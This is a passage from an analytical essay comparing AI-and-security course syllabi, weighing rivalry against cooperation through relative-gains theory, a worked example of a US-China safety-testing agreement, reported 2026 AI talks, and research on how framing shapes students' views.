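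Andrews relates this to "academic dependency", in which scholars in some countries rely on theories and standards from other countries. Western scholars tend to produce the theory, and scholars elsewhere supply local knowledge to test it. An older study of four leading IR journals found that fewer than 12 percent of contributors came from outside the United States. Instructors in Accra or Delhi who assign the best-known articles will therefore assign mostly American ones, regardless of their views on American policy.

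Four syllabi are too few to represent a continent. Andrews does not compare how often authors appear in the two groups because the groups differ so much in size. Many African departments had no syllabus online and did not answer emails. The universities in the study also came from a global ranking that favors rich institutions, so the study may have missed the courses that depart most from the Western canon.

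Courses on AI have further reasons to rely on American texts. American companies have the strongest models, and the US government writes the most important chip rules and publishes many of its documents free online in English. Students anywhere would have to read some of them. The 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which is commonly assigned in American courses, is also on reading lists at Jindal and in Berlin. It is a good source on what American officials feared, but a course that uses it as a general account of AI and security also adopts their view of what the problem is.

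The lack of Chinese sources is more surprising. None of the three foreign courses requires a text from a Chinese institution in its sessions on AI rivalry or chips, although China is one of the two main countries in each course's account of those subjects. Zwetsloot's American syllabus does include China's national AI strategy. Instructors who don't read Chinese could assign it too, because the Washington think tank New America published a full English translation in 2017. HKUST's readings are mostly American, so its course is not a good guide to how universities in Beijing or Shanghai teach the subject.

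## How do the courses weigh rivalry against cooperation?

We can measure the balance between rivalry and cooperation by sorting readings by their main question. A reading counts as cooperation if that question is how states limit something, share it or verify what others do, and as rivalry if it is how states compete or gain an advantage. Because we sort by question rather than conclusion, an article that concludes a ban would fail still counts as cooperation.

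The table applies this rule to the required works on AI and autonomous weapons in four syllabi. Zwetsloot does not separate required from optional works, so his row covers his general AI list and his short lists on AI arms control and an AI race, except for two works mainly about nuclear weapons.

| Syllabus | AI readings | Cooperation | Rivalry | Doubtful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot, 2018 | 13 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
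| MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Farrell, SAIS, 2024 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| *Markets, Models and Militaries*, Jindal, 2026 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 23 |

Readings about rivalry outnumber those clearly about cooperation by four to one. About half of all the readings are about neither and explain, for example, how machine learning works or how AI affects markets. The three clearly about cooperation are a law article on regulating autonomous weapons, an article on multilateral governance, and the United Nations page about its scientific panel on AI.

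The balance depends heavily on how the nine doubtful readings are counted. Counting them all as cooperation would tie the two sides at 12, while counting them all as rivalry would put rivalry ahead 21 to 3. MIT's doubtful reading is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in which a state limits itself without any agreement with other states. One of Farrell's is a report on military competition between the United States and China that also covers ways to manage its risks. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is on the Jindal list and proposes that governments restrain each other, but mostly by threatening sabotage.

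Four syllabi are a small sample, and another reader would sort some of these works differently. Reclassifying one reading changes MIT's share by 14 percentage points. The count also gives a web page the same weight as Scharre's whole book.

The balance shifts if we include works that aren't about AI or aren't required. Zwetsloot's full lists have 28 works under arms control and 27 under races, so his students would read plenty about cooperation, though mostly from the nuclear age. Farrell's optional readings include a paper on closer transatlantic cooperation on AI and another on aligning European and American rules. Both are about cooperation among allies, which can also serve rivalry, as when the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the American chip controls.

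### What the assignments ask for

Students usually spend longer on an assignment than on any single reading. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Simulated Shark Tank Pitch* (2024), pairs of students play start-up employees who have three minutes to persuade the Pentagon to buy a military technology. They must explain what it is, why the government should buy it and what it might replace. They don't have to explain how China would respond, although the security dilemma makes that an obvious question. The pitch counts for only 5 percent of the grade. The final paper leaves more room for cooperation, since a student could choose to write about an agreement, but the sample topics in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Short-Form Analytic Article (Final Paper)* (2024) are drones in the South China Sea and AI interference in American elections.

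Stanford's 2021 students could write about the "arms race" label or about whether the United States can learn from China's AI strategy. Blank also had them discuss in class whether a former Air Force software chief was right that China had already won, and how they would advise the Biden administration. None of these exercises required students to propose terms that both countries might accept. Egel's final paper on arms control and Sullivan's course at Harvard come closer to doing so.

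Students writing about how to beat a rival have to find its weaknesses, while students drafting an agreement have to work out what the rival wants, what each side would reveal and what happens if someone cheats. An instructor could have students do both kinds of work in MIT's pitch by adding one page on what limits they would accept on their product if China had it too.

### Why rivals turn down profitable deals

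Realists have an explanation for why a state might refuse a deal that would benefit it. Relative gains are what one state gains from cooperation compared with what its rival gains. Under anarchy, today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, so a state has to ask who gains more as well as whether it gains. Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

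*U* is the value of a deal to a state, *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much the state worries about the gap between the two gains. Grieco thinks states mainly fear falling behind, so the gap lowers the deal's value when the partner gains more. He expects *k* to be higher between adversaries and when a gain is easy to turn into power.

Even allies can worry about relative gains. In 1989, many members of Congress opposed a plan to develop the FSX fighter jet with Japan because they feared that Japanese companies would learn enough to compete with American aircraft makers. The deal went ahead after the two governments changed its terms.

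Liberals reply that states deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats today can lose the benefits of future cooperation. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes how British and German soldiers in the First World War often held their fire without any formal agreement. The same units faced each other for weeks, and each could punish an attack by shooting back. Commanders broke up many of these truces by ordering raids. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) adds that institutions make cooperation between states easier, partly by setting common standards.

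Later work suggests when each side is right. Robert Powell showed in 1991 that relative gains matter when a state could use its advantage to attack, and much less when it would lose more from war than it could gain. Duncan Snidal showed the same year that relative gains matter most when only two states are involved. Among many states, one that refuses a good deal falls behind those that accept it.

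Repeated dealings can also make an agreement harder to reach. In a 1998 article on bargaining and enforcement, which Zwetsloot lists, Fearon argues that when the sides expect a long relationship, cheating is less attractive, but each side has more reason to hold out for good terms because it will have to live with them for years.

### An agreement on safety testing

Suppose the United States and China agree to test their most advanced models before release, share their testing methods and warn each other about serious incidents. American developers are ahead, so Chinese testers would probably learn more. If the deal is worth 10 to the United States and 16 to China, its value to Washington under Grieco's formula is 10 − 6*k*. Washington should accept if *k* is below about 1.7.

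A smaller agreement might cover only warnings and common definitions. If it gives the United States 8 and China 9, the United States values it at 8 − *k* and prefers it to the larger deal whenever *k* is above 0.4. A government that worries about relative gains may therefore choose a smaller agreement without rejecting cooperation.

Powell's condition suggests what to put in it. Both countries would benefit from knowing that a model can help a terrorist make a biological weapon, because an outbreak could spread to either of them. Detailed results on a model's hacking ability are riskier to share, because the other side could use them in an attack.

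The liberal argument applies only in part, and hardly at all if one side expects the next model to give it a permanent lead. Developers release new models every few months, so the two countries would deal with each other repeatedly. American testers can download an open Chinese model and check whether China reported its results honestly. But the leading American models are closed, and neither country can easily test what the other keeps inside its companies. A promise to share warnings is even harder to enforce, because a government can't retaliate if it doesn't know that a warning was withheld.

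The two governments have started to discuss a version of this agreement. According to Fudan University, the presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold an AI dialogue, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing to hold talks. Before the talks began, the analyst Paul Triolo expected them to aim for basic terms such as a definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

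Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Leaving them out protected the AI talks from the dispute over chips, but it also meant Washington couldn't offer better chips in return for more openness about testing, which would have been an obvious way to even out the gains. China's commerce ministry describes the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

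Trump and Xi then agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 10, Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep people in control of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the November round was still pending, and officials had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

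The threshold will be hard to set. The Washington Examiner article mentions that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Washington might not want to call Beijing about such an incident, because doing so would warn the country it suspected.

People on both sides have defended or explained the US-China AI talks in terms of relative gains. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent says the countries can talk because the United States is "in the lead". Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators read American interest in the talks as fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes former American officials who argue that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument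 may persuade skeptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less, much as Iraq held back information from weapons inspectors.

So far, the result looks like the smaller agreement in the example, with a channel and a promise to keep talking but no binding limits or inspections. Grieco's theory explains this caution well, but it explains less well why the United States, which has the lead, proposed the alert system, unless it thinks an accident in China could also harm Americans.

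### Does a security frame create the rivalry it describes?

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde use the word securitization for a political move in which a leader presents an issue as a threat to survival. If the audience agrees, the leader can take measures that people would normally reject. Critics who apply this idea to AI worry that secrecy and haste come to seem natural when governments and universities treat AI mainly as a security matter.

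Critics' strongest claim is that the rivalry frame is self-fulfilling. Graduates who have learned to expect China to cheat will recommend that the United States rush, and China will then rush too, as can happen in a stag hunt. But this argument holds only if courses change what students believe and those students later change policy. No one has shown either step for AI. Much of the influence probably also runs from policy to courses. Farrell, for example, could assign articles on chip controls only after the controls existed.

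Critics also say that a focus on rivals crowds out risks that countries share, such as accidents or terrorists who misuse AI. The reading lists only partly support this. None of the five works in MIT's AI sessions is mainly about accidents or loss of control. But in their week on militaries, the Jindal students read Bostrom on losing control of superintelligence. Zwetsloot also includes a report by Richard Danzig on how armed forces could lose control of technologies they adopt in pursuit of superiority.

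Framing an issue in terms of security can even help countries cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. Berkowitz notes that some people compare the new AI channel to that hotline.

Instructors can reply that they have to prepare students for the world as it is. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Instructor Insights* (2024), Lin-Greenberg says he wants to give students insights they can apply after graduation. An official who has never studied deterrence or export controls will be little help in a negotiation with China, and a course that left out the rivalry would mislead students.

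The reply convincingly defends teaching rivalry, but it doesn't justify teaching little else. Graduates who join the Treasury or the State Department in 2027 may have to decide what counts as an AI incident, what an American warning should reveal and whether to believe a Chinese warning.

### Evidence on framing and on students

In the most direct experiment, from 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). One group read a short nationalist message about competition with China, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. All then rated two policies: investing more in military AI to keep up with China, and working hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

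The nationalist message made little difference, while the message about the dangers of an arms race lowered support for military investment. Respondents on average slightly favored both policies, and many did not see them as alternatives. This is evidence against the idea that a few sentences about a race will make people hawkish. But the experiment is eight years old, and respondents had already been exposed to news about China. It is also weak evidence about the effects of a semester of reading, because respondents read only a paragraph.

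Experiments with games suggest that labels can matter more when people have to act. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs under two names. About two thirds cooperated at first when the experimenters called it the Community Game, but only about one third did when they called it the Wall Street Game. The name probably changed what players expected their partners to do, and critics fear the word "race" has the same effect. Governments have more information and more time than students in a laboratory, so the effect on them could be much smaller.

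Some evidence suggests that courses change students, though it comes from economics. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 1993 that economics majors defected in 60 percent of prisoner's dilemma games, compared with 39 percent for other students. Less cooperative people may be more likely to choose economics, so the researchers also asked students at the start and end of a semester how honest they and others would be in hypothetical situations, such as finding a lost envelope of money. Students in a course that emphasized game theory became more cynical than students in an astronomy course. This suggests that teaching played a part but does not prove it, because the students chose their courses.

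No experiment appears to have followed students through a course on AI and security. A large introductory course could run one cheaply by randomly assigning half of its discussion groups a memo on how to stay ahead of China and the other half a memo on a testing agreement. Before the assignment, at the end of the semester and a year later, it could ask all the students what they think China wants and which policies they support.

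### The readings and the record of 2025 and 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 expert members serve in a personal capacity and summarize research on AI's capabilities and risks. They can't inspect laboratories or limit models. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026, so the country with the strongest developers may give the panel little attention. The panel could still help with one problem in the US-China talks by giving both sides a description of the risks that neither government wrote.

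On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. The letter is unusual because the signers work for companies that might lose sales if development slowed.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model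 to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The waiting period shows why a domestic rule raises the question of relative gains. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and do not wait. One 90-day wait would cut the American lead in half, and two would nearly eliminate it. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies learn partly from American releases, because a delay would then slow them too. It would be smaller still if China accepted the same wait, though inspectors would have to confirm that companies were not secretly using finished models.

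David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to benefit themselves. His suspicion is reasonable because a large company can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new competitor. But a rule that benefits a company can also make the public safer, so Congress would have to judge each provision separately. Exempting small developers from most of the requirements, for example, would answer much of Sacks's objection.

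Of these efforts, only the UN panel appears in the required readings of any syllabus in the table. *Markets, Models and Militaries* assigns the panel's page. It also recommends the report of the UN advisory body that preceded the panel, along with the Bletchley Declaration, in which the United States, China and other countries recognized in 2023 that advanced AI could cause serious harm. The other three syllabi predate the 2026 proposals.

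The other published syllabi for fall 2026 don't list the September talks, the employees' letter or Amodei's plan either. Most instructors wrote their syllabi before the talks and Amodei's essay, though the letter came out in July. Krause's students may still have discussed these events, since his weekly readings can change.
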